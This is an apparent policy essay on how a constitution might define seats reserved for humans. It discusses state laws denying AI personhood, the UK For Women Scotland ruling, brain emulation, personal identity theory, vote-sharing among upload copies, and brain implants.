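Idaho's law, the earliest of these, is two sentences long. According to *Idaho Legislation*, the 2022 statute denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects" and protects the status of corporations, municipalities and other entities that the state already recognised. It defines neither AI nor humans. An upload's lawyer could argue that intelligence a human acquired over a lifetime is not artificial, and could also dispute whether a running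 mind is an inanimate object. The legislature put the section in a chapter on who can be a party to a civil lawsuit, not in election law.

North Dakota followed in 2023 by adding a similar list of exclusions to its general definition of "person". Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023) traces the law to fears that digital systems would replace human government, a motive closer to the worry behind human-only seats.

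Utah's 2024 law instead bars governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood for anything on a list, so it binds officials as well as defining a status. The list includes AI, bodies of water, weather and plants, and ends with any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being. The law relies on biologists for that classification.

Missouri's HB 1746, which is still a bill, is much more detailed. It would declare all AI systems non-sentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or serving as an officer, director or manager of any corporation, partnership "or other legal entity". The ban on serving in these roles comes closest to a rule on who may sit in a chamber, but its context is company law, and a court might well decide that it doesn't cover a legislature. The bill defines "person" as a natural person or any entity with legal personhood under state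 law, excluding AI systems, so it has the same gap as Tennessee's.

None of these measures defines a human. They were written to deny AI legal personhood, which companies already have, whereas a human-only chamber needs a definition that covers humans and nothing else.

More such bills are coming, and not only from conservatives. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reported in September that Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic representative from Lexington, was introducing one.

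### Whether it is too early to legislate

Alexander and Caviola, writing the same month, count such bills in twelve states since 2022 and think all of them premature. Since AI systems already lack legal personhood, the bills' main effect is to stop judges from recognising it later. Alexander and Caviola object that this closes off options before anyone knows which would be useful. Some scholars think that an AI agent able to own property and sign contracts would be easier to hold accountable, because a court could take away its money or computing power. Alexander and Caviola also suggest that letting AI agents vote might align them with human norms of civic duty. They criticise the newer bills for confusing the limited personhood of corporations with the fuller kind that humans have, and for declaring AI non-conscious while scientists still disagree. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI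 Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) similarly objects that every such law closes the question permanently.

Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that waiting is the greater danger. They think granting AI almost any right, including the right to run a company without humans, starts a slide towards disempowering humans. They report that Delaware is already exploring something like a single-member company run by an AI agent, which would in practice give that agent a corporation's rights. They hold that a being deserves human-type personhood only if it has a unified consciousness that lasts over time and includes good and bad experiences. They think current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious at all, and that their swarm-like nature would disqualify them even if they were.

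A definition that applies only to human seats avoids much of this dispute. It need not declare digital minds non-conscious, and legislators could still let them own property, sue, or vote for the other seats. Alexander and Caviola prefer narrow bans to broad ones. But their worry about laws that are hard to undo applies even more strongly here. If the seat-holders can veto constitutional amendments, they can veto changes to the definition that gives them their seats. A scheduled review in which the seat-holders have a voice but no veto would reduce that risk.

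The dispute also gives a reason to avoid the phrase "natural person". *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) distinguishes fictional personhood, which corporations have, from non-fictional personhood, which humans have. It tentatively concludes that the non-fictional kind may suit some advanced AI systems best if the law is to stay coherent. If a court agreed, those systems might become eligible for seats reserved for "natural persons" without any vote on the matter. Reserving the seats for living members of *Homo sapiens* would prevent this.

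### Biological category or certified status: *For Women Scotland*

A definition can also fail because another statute lets people change category. The leading recent example is *For Women Scotland v The Scottish Ministers*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in April 2025. The parallel concerns drafting only, because nobody in the case doubted that trans people are human, whereas people do dispute whether an upload is a person.

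The case began with a Scottish law of 2018 that set a target for women to make up half of the non-executive members of public boards. Its definition of "woman" included some trans women. The campaign group For Women Scotland challenged the definition, and in 2022 an appeal court held that the Scottish Parliament had no power to enact it. Ministers then issued new guidance, based on the UK's Equality Act 2010, that a trans woman counted as a woman if she held a gender recognition certificate. Under the Gender Recognition Act 2004, a certificate changes a person's gender "for all purposes", but the same Act allows other legislation to make exceptions. The judges had to decide whether the Equality Act made one.

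The judges held unanimously that "woman" and "sex" in the Equality Act refer to biological sex, so a gender recognition certificate does not bring a trans woman within the Act's definition of a woman. Much of their reasoning was that the word should have one meaning throughout the Act. The provisions on pregnancy and maternity protect women, and only biological women can become pregnant, so if certificates counted, a pregnant trans man who held one would lose that protection. They thought the provisions on single-sex services and sexual orientation also made sense only on the biological reading. Counting certificates would also be difficult in practice, because they are confidential and an organisation often cannot tell which trans people have one. The judges stressed that they were interpreting one Act, not settling what a woman is in general, and that trans people keep the Act's protection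 against discrimination for gender reassignment.

Critics mainly object that the ruling takes away much of what Parliament gave certificate holders in 2004. Parliament passed the Gender Recognition Act after the European Court of Human Rights ruled, in *Goodwin v United Kingdom* (2002), that the UK had violated a trans woman's rights by refusing to recognise her gender in law. The court said that trans people should not have to live in an intermediate zone between the sexes, and critics say the ruling returns them to it by making someone a woman under one statute and a man under another. Melanie Field, a former civil servant who worked on the Equality Act, has said that its makers intended certificate holders to count under their certified sex. Some critics also object that the Supreme Court refused to let two trans legal experts intervene in the case. Defenders of the ruling answer that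 judges must interpret the words Parliament enacted, whatever officials remember intending, and that the 2004 Act provided for exceptions.

A country with uploads could easily repeat this. Suppose it lets a registrar certify Ana's upload as the same person as the original "for all purposes", so that the upload keeps Ana's house, pension and marriage. Ten years later, the country creates seats reserved for "humans", without mentioning certificates, and the upload stands for one. Her opponents point out that the new law repeatedly mentions food, air and medicine, which make no sense for software. She replies that the state promised to treat her as the same person as the original, who was human. Both arguments are reasonable, and a court would have to choose between them in the middle of an election.

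The legislature can make that choice in advance by stating whether a certificate of continuity counts for the human seats. If the seats exist to protect bodily needs, it should not count. If they exist to keep a bargain with people who were alive at the time, a certificate is probably the only workable way for an upload to claim her share, and the country would have to decide who issues it and on what evidence. It could not keep such certificates confidential, as the UK does, because voters and rival candidates would need to know how a seat-holder qualified.

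## Brain emulations: when an upload could qualify

Whoever certified that Ana's upload was still Ana would have to decide whether the clinic had modelled her brain accurately, and whether an accurate model of a brain continues the life of the person it came from. Neuroscientists may eventually answer the first question. Philosophers have argued over the second for decades, and a legislature that wants to enrol or exclude uploads can't wait for them to agree.

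### How a clinic would make an upload

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, and building a model that runs. For Ana, the process would go roughly as follows.

While she is alive, the clinic records the activity of her neurons as she talks, remembers and makes decisions. After her death, technicians treat the brain with chemicals that preserve its structure, remove it and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. Electron microscopes photograph every slice in enough detail to show the synapses, the junctions between neurons. AI software lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram of the whole brain, called a connectome.

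A connectome shows which neurons connect but not how each one behaves. Modellers therefore represent each neuron with equations and adjust the equations until the model reproduces the activity the clinic recorded. They then connect the running model to a simulated or robotic body and compare its behaviour with the original's.

Slicing destroys the brain, so with existing methods Ana would be dead before her upload first ran. Nobody has the technology to map every synapse in her brain and leave her alive.

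Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect such recording to remain extremely difficult in mammals for the foreseeable future. So the clinic would have to infer how most of Ana's neurons behaved from their shape and chemistry, using rules learned from other brains. Part of the upload would then be an educated guess about a typical human, which would make it slightly like Emma, the emulation averaged from thousands of volunteers.

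Zanichelli and colleagues contrast emulation with simulation, which matches the original's behaviour without reproducing its internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation would remember the event or admit to having forgotten it. Ana left twenty years of parliamentary speeches, so anyone could cheaply make a chatbot that sounded like her, but it would be a simulation rather than an upload.

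### How far the work has got

The largest finished brain map is of a male fruit fly. In September, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced in *A connectomics milestone* that their team and its partners had mapped the fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synapses. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many, and Januszewski and Jain say that modelling one remains out of reach. The largest piece of human brain mapped in similar detail by 2025 was about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. It contained some 16,000 identified cells, and people had fully checked 104 of them.

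In 2025 researchers published a map of a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. According to Princeton University (2025), they have also used the project's data to build "digital twin" models, which help them develop hypotheses to test in the laboratory.

The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a much bigger model of an entire mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Its makers built it from databases of cell types and connections, so it isn't a copy of any particular mouse's cortex. The simulation shows that a computer can run a detailed model of that size, but an upload would also need the wiring of one individual.

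Mapping brains is getting cheaper. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, reports a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and that human checking would add $7–21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues say that newer AI methods have cut the cost of checking to about that of imaging. They put the cost per neuron at about $16,500 for the first worm connectome and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 a neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a fall towards $1 per neuron by 2030 and uses a budget of $100 billion for a human brain. At that price, the first uploads would be very rich people or people chosen by a government or company. Copying them afterwards would cost only the computers to run them on.

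In March 2026 the head of the startup Eon Systems announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more modest result. Its engineers joined an existing, simplified model of about 140,000 fly neurons to an existing virtual body. Every 15 milliseconds the program feeds sensory signals into the brain model and reads the activity of a few output neurons, which then trigger ready-made routines for walking, turning, grooming or feeding. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that a short script (if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed) could replace the brain model and the video would look much the same. Eon Systems acknowledges that the model largely lacks learning. An upload of Ana with that limitation could not remember the morning's debate in the afternoon.

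Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* how misleading lifelike behaviour can be. They connected the wiring of a worm, which has 302 neurons and no legs, to a virtual fly. A separate neural network, trained to imitate real flies, turned the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked very realistically. They think a randomly wired network would have worked just as well as the worm's.

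Someone could do the same with a politician by passing the output of any brain model through a language model trained on her speeches. The result would sound like Ana however bad the brain model was. To detect this, officials would have to compare the model's activity with recordings from the living brain and check how it responds when they disturb particular neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests of this kind but say the field has no standard ones. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* also calls for agreed success criteria. A statute passed today could require a "faithful emulation", but it would have to leave the test to later regulations.

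### Three theories of what makes someone the same person

Even if the clinic does everything right and the upload remembers, reasons and decides just as Ana would have, philosophers disagree about whether it is Ana.

On the psychological view, which Derek Parfit developed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a person continues through overlapping chains of memories, intentions, beliefs and character. Ana at sixty may remember almost nothing of being nineteen, but she remembers being forty, and at forty she remembered being nineteen. Parfit thought any cause could carry the chain forward, even an unreliable one that happened to work, so a computer model would do. For identity, he also required that the chain not split in two.

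Eric Olson argues in *The Human Animal* (1997) that each of us is a biological organism. The human animal in Ana's chair has a working brain, so it thinks. If Ana were something else, there would be two thinkers in the chair, which seems absurd. On this view, Ana is the animal and lasts as long as its basic life functions do. She existed before birth, when she had no memories, and would still exist in a permanent vegetative state, but she would not exist on a computer.

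Critics of Olson's theory usually raise the case of a transplant. If surgeons moved Ana's cerebrum, the part of the brain that does most of her thinking, into another body, most people would expect her to wake up there. Olson accepts that, on his theory, she would stay behind with an empty skull, but he allows that what we care about in survival may follow a person's psychology even when the person stays behind. His theory therefore gives a reason to deny that the upload is Ana, but it does not by itself show that the upload should lose her political rights.

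David Chalmers's argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) begins with a man whose surgeons replace 1% of his brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job, until no original tissue is left after a hundred months. It is hard to believe that any single operation would kill him, and if he survives each one, he survives them all. The surgeons could also work faster, finishing in a day, or in a minute. If speed makes no difference, replacing everything at once should preserve him too.

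A critic can attack the assumption that small changes never add up to a large one, since losing one hair does not make anyone bald but losing them all does. A critic can also accept gradual replacement but reject sudden replacement, because in the gradual case a working brain continues throughout. Chalmers was more willing to trust the gradual method. The argument therefore gives more support to someone who replaced her brain bit by bit, as Tomas may be doing with his implants, than to Ana, whose clinic uploaded her only after she died.

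### When scanning destroys the original

Bostrom and Shulman compare cases like Ana's to waking from a coma. They hold that a mind depends on the computation a brain carries out, not on what the brain is made of, so the right program on silicon could be conscious. They also accept that "teleportation" from one computer to another can satisfy an interest in surviving. Their view matches much of what people want from survival, since Ana's upload still has her memories, plans and family.

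An opponent can reply that the comparison assumes what it is meant to prove, because the coma patient wakes with the same living brain. On Olson's view, Ana died in the clinic. Some philosophers and scientists also doubt that an upload would be conscious. John Searle argued in 1980 that we have no more reason to expect a simulated mind to understand than to expect a simulated rainstorm to drench us. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on a system's physical structure, and a conventional computer would have almost no consciousness even while running a perfect model of a brain.

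Bostrom and Shulman reject both positions. They argue that a good theory of consciousness should help explain why we talk about consciousness at all. Integrated information theory fails this test, because it allows two systems that talk and act the same way to differ completely in how conscious they are. An opponent can answer that a theory might explain human consciousness without implying that everything that talks like a human is conscious.

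The upload's own testimony would not show whether Ana had survived, because an accurate model of her would sincerely insist that she had, even if she hadn't. The clinic could not find out by experiment either, since every successful upload would give the same answer.

An official still has to decide, and the two mistakes have different consequences. Excluding an upload who really is Ana disenfranchises a citizen. If the upload is not conscious, admitting it gives a place to something with no interests to represent. Wrongly admitting one seat-holder would do limited damage, but repeating the mistake across an electorate could move power from people to machines that merely resemble them.

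### When the original is still alive

Suppose a future clinic can scan Ana without harming her. She wakes up in bed while her upload starts running on a computer down the corridor. Almost nobody would say that the woman in the bed had become the copy, or that the clinic could now kill her without loss. She is still Ana, and the upload is a different person who remembers being her.

This case gives opponents of uploading their best argument. The upload is related to Ana's earlier brain in the same way as it would have been if the scan had destroyed that brain. If the upload is not Ana while she is still alive in bed, it is hard to see how killing her would make it her.

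Parfit would answer that identity does depend on whether there is a rival, and that this shows identity is not what matters. He imagined learning that he would die within a few days and that a replica on Mars would carry on his life, and concluded that this was about as good as ordinary survival. Many readers do not believe him, and the woman in the bed would probably still be afraid to die.

The original should keep her place on a human roll while she lives, so the rule is easier to write than the philosophy. It is harder to decide what should happen if she dies five years after the scan and the upload asks to take her place. By then the upload lacks five years of her life and has five years of its own. Unlike a house, a vote normally can't be inherited, and a state that made an exception would let people who could afford a scan keep their political power indefinitely. Someone whose original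 brain was destroyed in the upload would keep that power too, but no living original would ever have competed with the upload for it.

### When there are two uploads

If the clinic destroys Ana's brain and starts two identical uploads at the same moment, neither has a better claim to be Ana. Bernard Williams raised this problem in the 1950s by imagining two men who both seemed to remember the life of Guy Fawkes. They could not both be Fawkes, since they were two people, and nothing favoured one over the other. On Parfit's account neither upload is Ana, although either would have been if the clinic had started only that one. This is odd, because it makes Ana's survival depend on whether a second upload is running on another computer. Parfit again replied that each upload preserves what matters, so having two should not count as a failure.

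Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. A registrar may be able to leave it open too, just as a court divides an estate between two heirs with equal claims without deciding which of them is the deceased. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that closely related instances could hold some rights and responsibilities collectively. They point out that we already hold people responsible for what they did decades ago, and two new copies may be more alike than one person is at twenty and at sixty.

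Under all three theories, two uploads of Ana cannot both have a full claim to the place she held. Each might still claim a place as a new person, but a promise made to Ana does not cover new people.

### Five rules

| Rule | Ana's upload | What the authority must verify |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude all uploads | Ineligible | That the claimant has a living human body and brain |
| Admit one registered instance per formerly enrolled human | Eligible if she is the one registered | That the original was on the roll and has died; that the upload is a faithful emulation of her; which instance is voting or sitting |
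| Make copies share one vote or one candidacy | Eligible for a share | That the original was on the roll and has died; that each claimant came from her; how many claimants there are |
| Give uploads their own seats | Eligible only for an upload seat | That the claimant came from a human brain, and is not an AI built to pass as an upload |
| Admit an upload until it is copied, edited or sped up beyond a limit | Eligible for now | That the original was on the roll and has died; that the upload is faithful; everything that later happens to its software |

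Excluding all uploads is much the easiest rule to run, but it would make some dying voters choose between possible survival and their vote.

Registering one instance avoids having to decide which of several copies is the real Ana. But the choice is arbitrary, and an identical copy that started a second later gets nothing. The authority also has to recognise the registered instance. Ana would need something that nobody can duplicate along with her, such as a key locked inside a particular machine, because any copy made after she learned a password would know it too. The statute would have to provide for a replacement when that machine broke.

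If copies share a vote, the authority does not have to find all of them, because a secret copy adds nothing to the total and only gives up its own share. To cheat, copies would have to pass as uploads of different people, and officials could check for this using the roll and the clinics' records. A shared candidacy is more awkward, because the copies have to agree on which of them will stand for election.

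Separate seats avoid the question of whether Ana survived, but the legislature must then decide how many to create. New Zealand set the number of Māori seats at four in 1867 and kept it there for more than a century, although the Māori population would have justified more. Since the 1990s the number has depended on how many people enrol on the Māori roll. If the number of upload seats depended on how many uploads enrolled, people could gain seats by copying themselves. Basing the number on how many humans had been scanned would prevent that. Even then, whoever made the most copies would win all the upload seats unless copies shared votes in those elections as well.

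Under a rule that admits uploads until they change, Ana's eligibility depends on what has actually happened to her. The speed limit is easy to justify. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to think at least thousands of times faster than humans, given enough hardware. At a thousand times human speed, an upload would have the equivalent of nearly six weeks to work on amendments during a one-hour lunch break. Editing is harder to define, because an upload that learns changes constantly. The statute would have to distinguish learning from changes that someone else makes to the upload's software, and specify whether repairs count as editing.

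This last rule also needs the most surveillance. Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector that examines a private computer, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and then discards its memories. They add that cryptography may make some things easier to hide. Digital minds could also be copied against their will. If any copy ended Ana's eligibility, an opponent could unseat her by stealing one and running it. She should lose her seat only for copies she authorised, and stolen copies should get no vote.

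The first rule in the table is enough for seats meant to protect bodily needs. I would not choose a single rule for seats meant to keep a bargain, because voting and holding a seat raise different problems. Copies of an upload can share a vote, but only one registered instance should hold a seat, with limits on how it can be edited and how fast it can run.

### Votes on a roll of ten million

Suppose that 10 million people are on the human roll. One in a thousand of them, or 10,000 people, upload destructively, and each upload makes 2,000 copies. There are now 9,990,000 biological humans and 2,001 running instances of each uploaded person, or 20,010,000 uploads in all. If every instance has a full vote, the roll grows to 30 million and uploads hold 66.7% of the votes, enough to decide every election if they vote together.

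Even 999 copies each would be enough for the uploads to outnumber the biological humans. Ten people could also outnumber them by running a million instances each.

If copies share votes, the roll stays at 10 million. The uploads hold 10,000 votes, or 0.1%, and each instance has 1/2,001 of a vote. Further copying only makes each instance's fraction smaller. Registering one instance per person gives the same total, but that person's other 2,000 instances have no say in how it votes. If the scans had left the originals alive, each original would have to either keep the whole vote or share it with the uploads, since otherwise 10,000 people would gain a second vote by being scanned.

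Uploads could make up a much larger share of voters in one district than they do nationally. If there were 100 human seats with about 100,000 voters each, and all the uploads registered in one district, they would cast about 9% of the votes there, enough to decide a close race. An upload has no home in the usual sense and could move to another district by changing servers. The simplest remedy is to keep each upload registered in the district where the original person last lived.

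Vote-sharing also does not stop biological humans from becoming a minority if most people upload. If 6 million of the 10 million uploaded, they would hold 60% of the votes without making any copies. That may be fair if the seats exist to honor a bargain with those people, but it would defeat the purpose of seats meant to protect bodily needs.

### After ten years apart

When Ana's copies first start running, sharing one vote matters little to them because they would all vote the same way. Ten years later, one manages a hospital, another has married and moved abroad, and several have joined the party Ana spent her career opposing. They have had little to do with one another since they were copied, and each now has about as much reason as any other adult to want her own vote.

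How the copies divide their vote starts to matter at this point. If the majority decides for everyone, 1,200 copies who favour one candidate cast the whole vote and the other 801 are ignored. If each copy casts her own fraction, the candidates receive about 0.6 and 0.4 of a vote. Fractional voting also spares the copies from negotiating before every election, so it is the better method from the beginning.

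Fractional votes don't resolve the larger objection that each copy counts for so little. Identical twins come from one embryo, yet each has a full vote. A defender of sharing can reply that parents can't produce 2,000 twins in an afternoon to win an election. That is a reason to control copying, but it does not show that a copy who has lived her own life for ten years deserves less of a say.

Giving each copy a full vote after ten years, the obvious remedy, would raise Schwitzgebel's worry about a seven-year wait, because the 20 million extra votes in the example would arrive all at once. The waiting period would also have to run in calendar time, because an upload running at a thousand times human speed would experience ten years in less than four days.

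Testing whether copies have diverged would be no better. Someone who wanted to pass could give the copies different jobs, hobbies and friends while leaving their political loyalties alone. To catch this, officials would have to ask the copies how they vote, which would end the secret ballot. A quota would be safer but almost useless to the copies. If the state granted 10,000 of them full votes each year, the last of the 20 million would wait 2,000 years.

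The state could instead warn people before they copy themselves that all the copies will share one vote for the human seats. Every copy would then remember having agreed. This consent has some weight, but Bostrom and Shulman warn against relying on consent when an unusually compliant individual can copy itself into an enormous exploited class. People who minded losing their vote would make few copies, so most copies would come from people who did not mind. Those copies might change their views over ten years.

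Vote-sharing for the human seats is therefore easier to defend if copies that have grown apart can get full votes for the rest of the legislature. Without those votes, sharing would leave 20 million separate adults with less than 0.1% of the say over the laws they live under. If copies can get full votes, the state would still have to control mass copying by some other means, such as permits.

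## Augmented people: how much change is compatible with a human seat

Nobody doubts that Tomas survived his operations. He has kept the same body and added devices to his brain one at a time, so a rule that takes away his human seat has to specify how much augmentation it allows.

### What brain implants do today

Very few people have a brain–computer interface, an implant that links brain activity to a computer. ISPR's *Why brain implants are more than a sci-fi fantasy* (2026) puts the worldwide number "only in the hundreds". In China, about 120 patients have had one for over a month and still have it, the scientist Hong Bo estimates in 澎湃新闻's *今年是中国脑机接口的临床应用元年* (2026). Elon Musk's company Neuralink reported a total of more than 30 in November 2026. US regulators had just let it start a pivotal trial, the kind of study that can support an application to sell a device, according to Silverman's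 *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026). Its rival Synchron had reached ten patients a year earlier, according to 脑机新声's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026), which warns against comparing one company's count with a whole country's. Older implants are much more common. Over a million people have received cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve.

Most of the new devices only read from the brain. In March 2026 China approved one for sale, a world first according to Scientific American's *China just approved its first brain implant for commercial use*. When someone with a spinal injury tries to grip, the device detects the attempt and inflates a glove that closes the hand. Xinhua's *Brain to regain* (2026) describes a man who had been paralysed for more than five years and now walks by imagining the movements. He has one implant in his brain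 and another that stimulates his spinal cord.

A man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, already uses an implant for work that resembles a legislator's. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, followed him for nearly two years. The 256 electrodes record from the brain area that controls speech. Every 80 milliseconds a neural network estimates which sounds he is trying to make, and language models choose the most likely words. A synthetic version of his old voice can read them out. He averaged 56 words a minute, compared with 6.8 through expert interpreters, and kept a full-time job. He rated 53% of his sentences as exactly right and corrected another 13% himself, while about 8% were wrong.

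Such devices can also pick up words that the user did not mean to say. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* reports that, in four participants, researchers decoded imagined sentences in real time and recovered some private inner speech while people counted or recalled sequences. The researchers also found reliable ways to block this. *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns* argues that speech implants can reveal far more of a person's inner life than any earlier sensor. A legislator would want to know who receives the recordings.

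Other implants write to the brain by stimulating neurons. Alexander (2026), in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, reports on a stroke patient whose implant both stimulates the brain and controls a computer. In the first human trial of a memory prosthesis, eight patients did about 35% better on a short-term memory task, according to *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* tested stimulation patterns for specific kinds of image. Memory changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and image category, and it improved almost twice as often as it got worse. *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation* found that stimulation improved recall when a computer timed it to moments of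 poor learning.

In all these trials, the patients' memories stayed in their brain tissue. Nobody has an implant that stores memories on a chip or reasons for the user, so Tomas's later devices are still hypothetical.

### Four harder cases

A constitution might last a century, so its drafters should consider what implants could become. Tomas's memory implant and outside computer are one example. His software might retrieve a fact, compare two amendments and give him a conclusion that felt like his own.

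Another is the gradual replacement of brain tissue, as in Chalmers's thought experiment about a man whose surgeons replace 1% of his brain each month. The nearest real project adds tissue instead of replacing it. Max Hodak of Science Corp. told TIME that a chip with 100,000 electrodes could grow into the brain and form a billion synapses. That is about a hundred-thousandth of the number in a human brain.

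People might also link their brains. In 2019 researchers at the University of Washington reported that groups of three had played a simple video game using caps that read two players' brain signals and a magnetic coil that stimulated the third player's brain. The Canadian twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in 2006 with a bridge of tissue between their brains, can each see through the other's eyes, according to their family. Blodgett-Ford (2021), in *Human Enhancements and Voting*, asks whether a group with a shared consciousness should have no vote, one vote or as many votes as it has members. Giving each member a vote is safer than it sounds, because linking three people creates no extra voters, whereas copying an upload does. Linked legislators would still threaten the independence of the chamber's judgement, much as a strict party whip does.

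The hardest case is a living human body that a digital mind controls remotely. Blodgett-Ford imagines an AI that connects to human bodies through neural implants, moves between them at will, and can occupy several at once. Each body would eat, breathe and pass a DNA test. One digital mind could therefore hold twenty seats reserved for humans, even if every seat-holder had to pass a medical examination.

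Whether the body may hold the seat depends largely on what has happened to the person whose body it was. If the whole brain has died, the person is legally dead in most countries, even while machines keep the heart beating, so a rule requiring a living human excludes the body. If the person is permanently unconscious but the brainstem still works, they are legally alive and the rule admits the body. If the person is awake but unable to resist, they are still eligible for the seat, but they are also the victim of a crime, and the state should free them before anyone discusses their vote.

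A drafter could try to separate these cases in at least four ways.

| Test | Man who speaks through an implant | Tomas | Person whose whole brain surgeons replaced gradually | Human body that a digital mind directs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the brain is artificial | Admits | Admits, since he has added more than he has replaced | Excludes | Admits, if the brain is mostly intact |
| Whether the person can function with the device off | Excludes, if functioning includes speech | Probably excludes | Excludes | Excludes, unless the original person wakes up |
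| Whether outsiders can update or control the device | Excludes, if updates count | Depends who controls his software | Depends who controls the circuits | Excludes |
| Whether the person was on the human roll before the change | Admits | Admits | Admits | Admits, if the original person was on it |

### Setting a percentage

A statute might disqualify anyone with more than half of their brain replaced. This runs into the paradox of the heap, attributed to Eubulides. If removing one grain of sand from a heap always leaves a heap, then even a single grain is a heap, and avoiding that conclusion requires naming the grain whose removal makes the difference. With 86 billion neurons in a brain, a person could have 43 billion replaced and still count as human under the statute, but replacing one more would disqualify them.

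A defender of a limit on artificial brain tissue can point out that laws often draw arbitrary lines. A voting age of eighteen is arbitrary, yet it works well enough. The paradox shows that no percentage marks the real boundary of humanity, but a legislature can still choose one for convenience. However, an age limit is easy to check from a birth record, and people who are too young only have to wait. A limit on artificial brain tissue would take away a right that someone already had, probably for good, and could lead people to refuse medical treatment.

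It is also unclear what the percentage should measure. About 69 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. Only about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, which is mainly responsible for language and planning. Surgeons could replace the entire cortex and leave the patient with over 80% of the original neurons. If they also replaced the wiring beneath the cortex, the patient would have lost about four-fifths of the brain by weight.

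Neither measure would count Tomas's outside computer, because it replaces nothing. His stroke probably destroyed more brain tissue than his surgeons removed. The digitally directed body could also stay under a percentage limit, since a few thousand electrodes in the right places might be enough to control it. Such a limit would be a poor rule even if everyone agreed on the number, because it misses the cases that worry people most.

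### Switching the device off

Turning the device off to see what the person can do seems more promising, because it tests whether a human mind is still at work. But many people depend on devices for more ordinary reasons, and some would die without a ventilator or a pacemaker. The man in Card and colleagues' study would still be able to think, but he would communicate too slowly to take part in a debate. Jennifer Wexton, a member of the US House of Representatives with a degenerative brain disease, gave a floor speech in 2024 through an AI model of her own voice, and a switch-off test that required speech would have unseated her.

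The test could also be dangerous. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, lists the loss of functions that users may depend on among the harms reported in studies. An official who ordered a demonstration would cause that harm on purpose, even if only for an hour.

A country that adopted the test would probably breach Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which more than 180 countries have joined. Article 29 requires states to let disabled people vote, stand for election and hold office on an equal basis with others, and to facilitate the use of assistive and new technologies where appropriate. The test would instead require candidates to manage without such technology.

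A drafter might limit the test to judgement, but that would raise its own problem under Article 29. Officials would leave Tomas's speech implant on, turn off anything that helps him remember or reason, and ask whether he could still follow a bill. In *Bujdosó v Hungary* (2013), the committee that monitors the convention found that Hungary had violated it by removing six people with intellectual disabilities from the electoral register because courts had placed them under guardianship. The committee added that individual capacity tests would also have been discriminatory. By that reasoning, a state may not test a disabled person's judgement as a condition of voting, whether or not the person has an implant.

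Other authorities are less strict. The European Court of Human Rights upheld Denmark's disenfranchisement of two people under guardianship in *Strøbye and Rosenlind v Denmark* (2021), and the United States has signed the UN disability convention but never ratified it. Article 29 may also give little help to a healthy person who buys a reasoning implant to gain an advantage. But officials would have to distinguish that person from someone whose memory was beginning to fail, and the two might have bought the same device. No legislature makes members without implants prove that they can follow a bill, so requiring this only of members with implants would be hard to justify.

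### Who can change the device

A legislator's independence depends more on whether outsiders can alter an implant than on how much the implant does. A company that can change a legislator's memory of a bill on the morning of a vote may decide how he votes, even if the implant is tiny. A legislator with a much larger implant may be as independent as anyone if nobody else can alter its software.

Taken literally, though, a ban on outside updates would exclude almost everyone with a modern implant. Card and colleagues replaced their participant's speech decoder with a better one during the study, and the system also retrained itself in the background on his sentences. Users need this support. When the company Second Sight ran short of money around 2020, it stopped supporting the artificial retinas of more than 350 people, and some later lost their sight again and could not get repairs.

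A workable rule would therefore allow maintenance but forbid anyone from using the software to steer Tomas. He could accept an update that fixed a fault in his software as long as he had agreed to it, could return to the previous version, and held the access keys. He could also freeze the software while the legislature was voting. Bostrom and Shulman worry that someone could reprogram a digital mind's goals. The same risk applies to any part of Tomas that runs on a company's servers, and these conditions reduce it.

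Speech implants show how hard it is to distinguish maintenance from steering. Their language models favour likely sequences of words, so if the brain signal is unclear, they could turn an unusual opinion into a more common one without anybody intending it. The man in the study could catch and correct such mistakes because the words appeared on a screen. A seat-holder with a similar device could confirm each vote in the same way.

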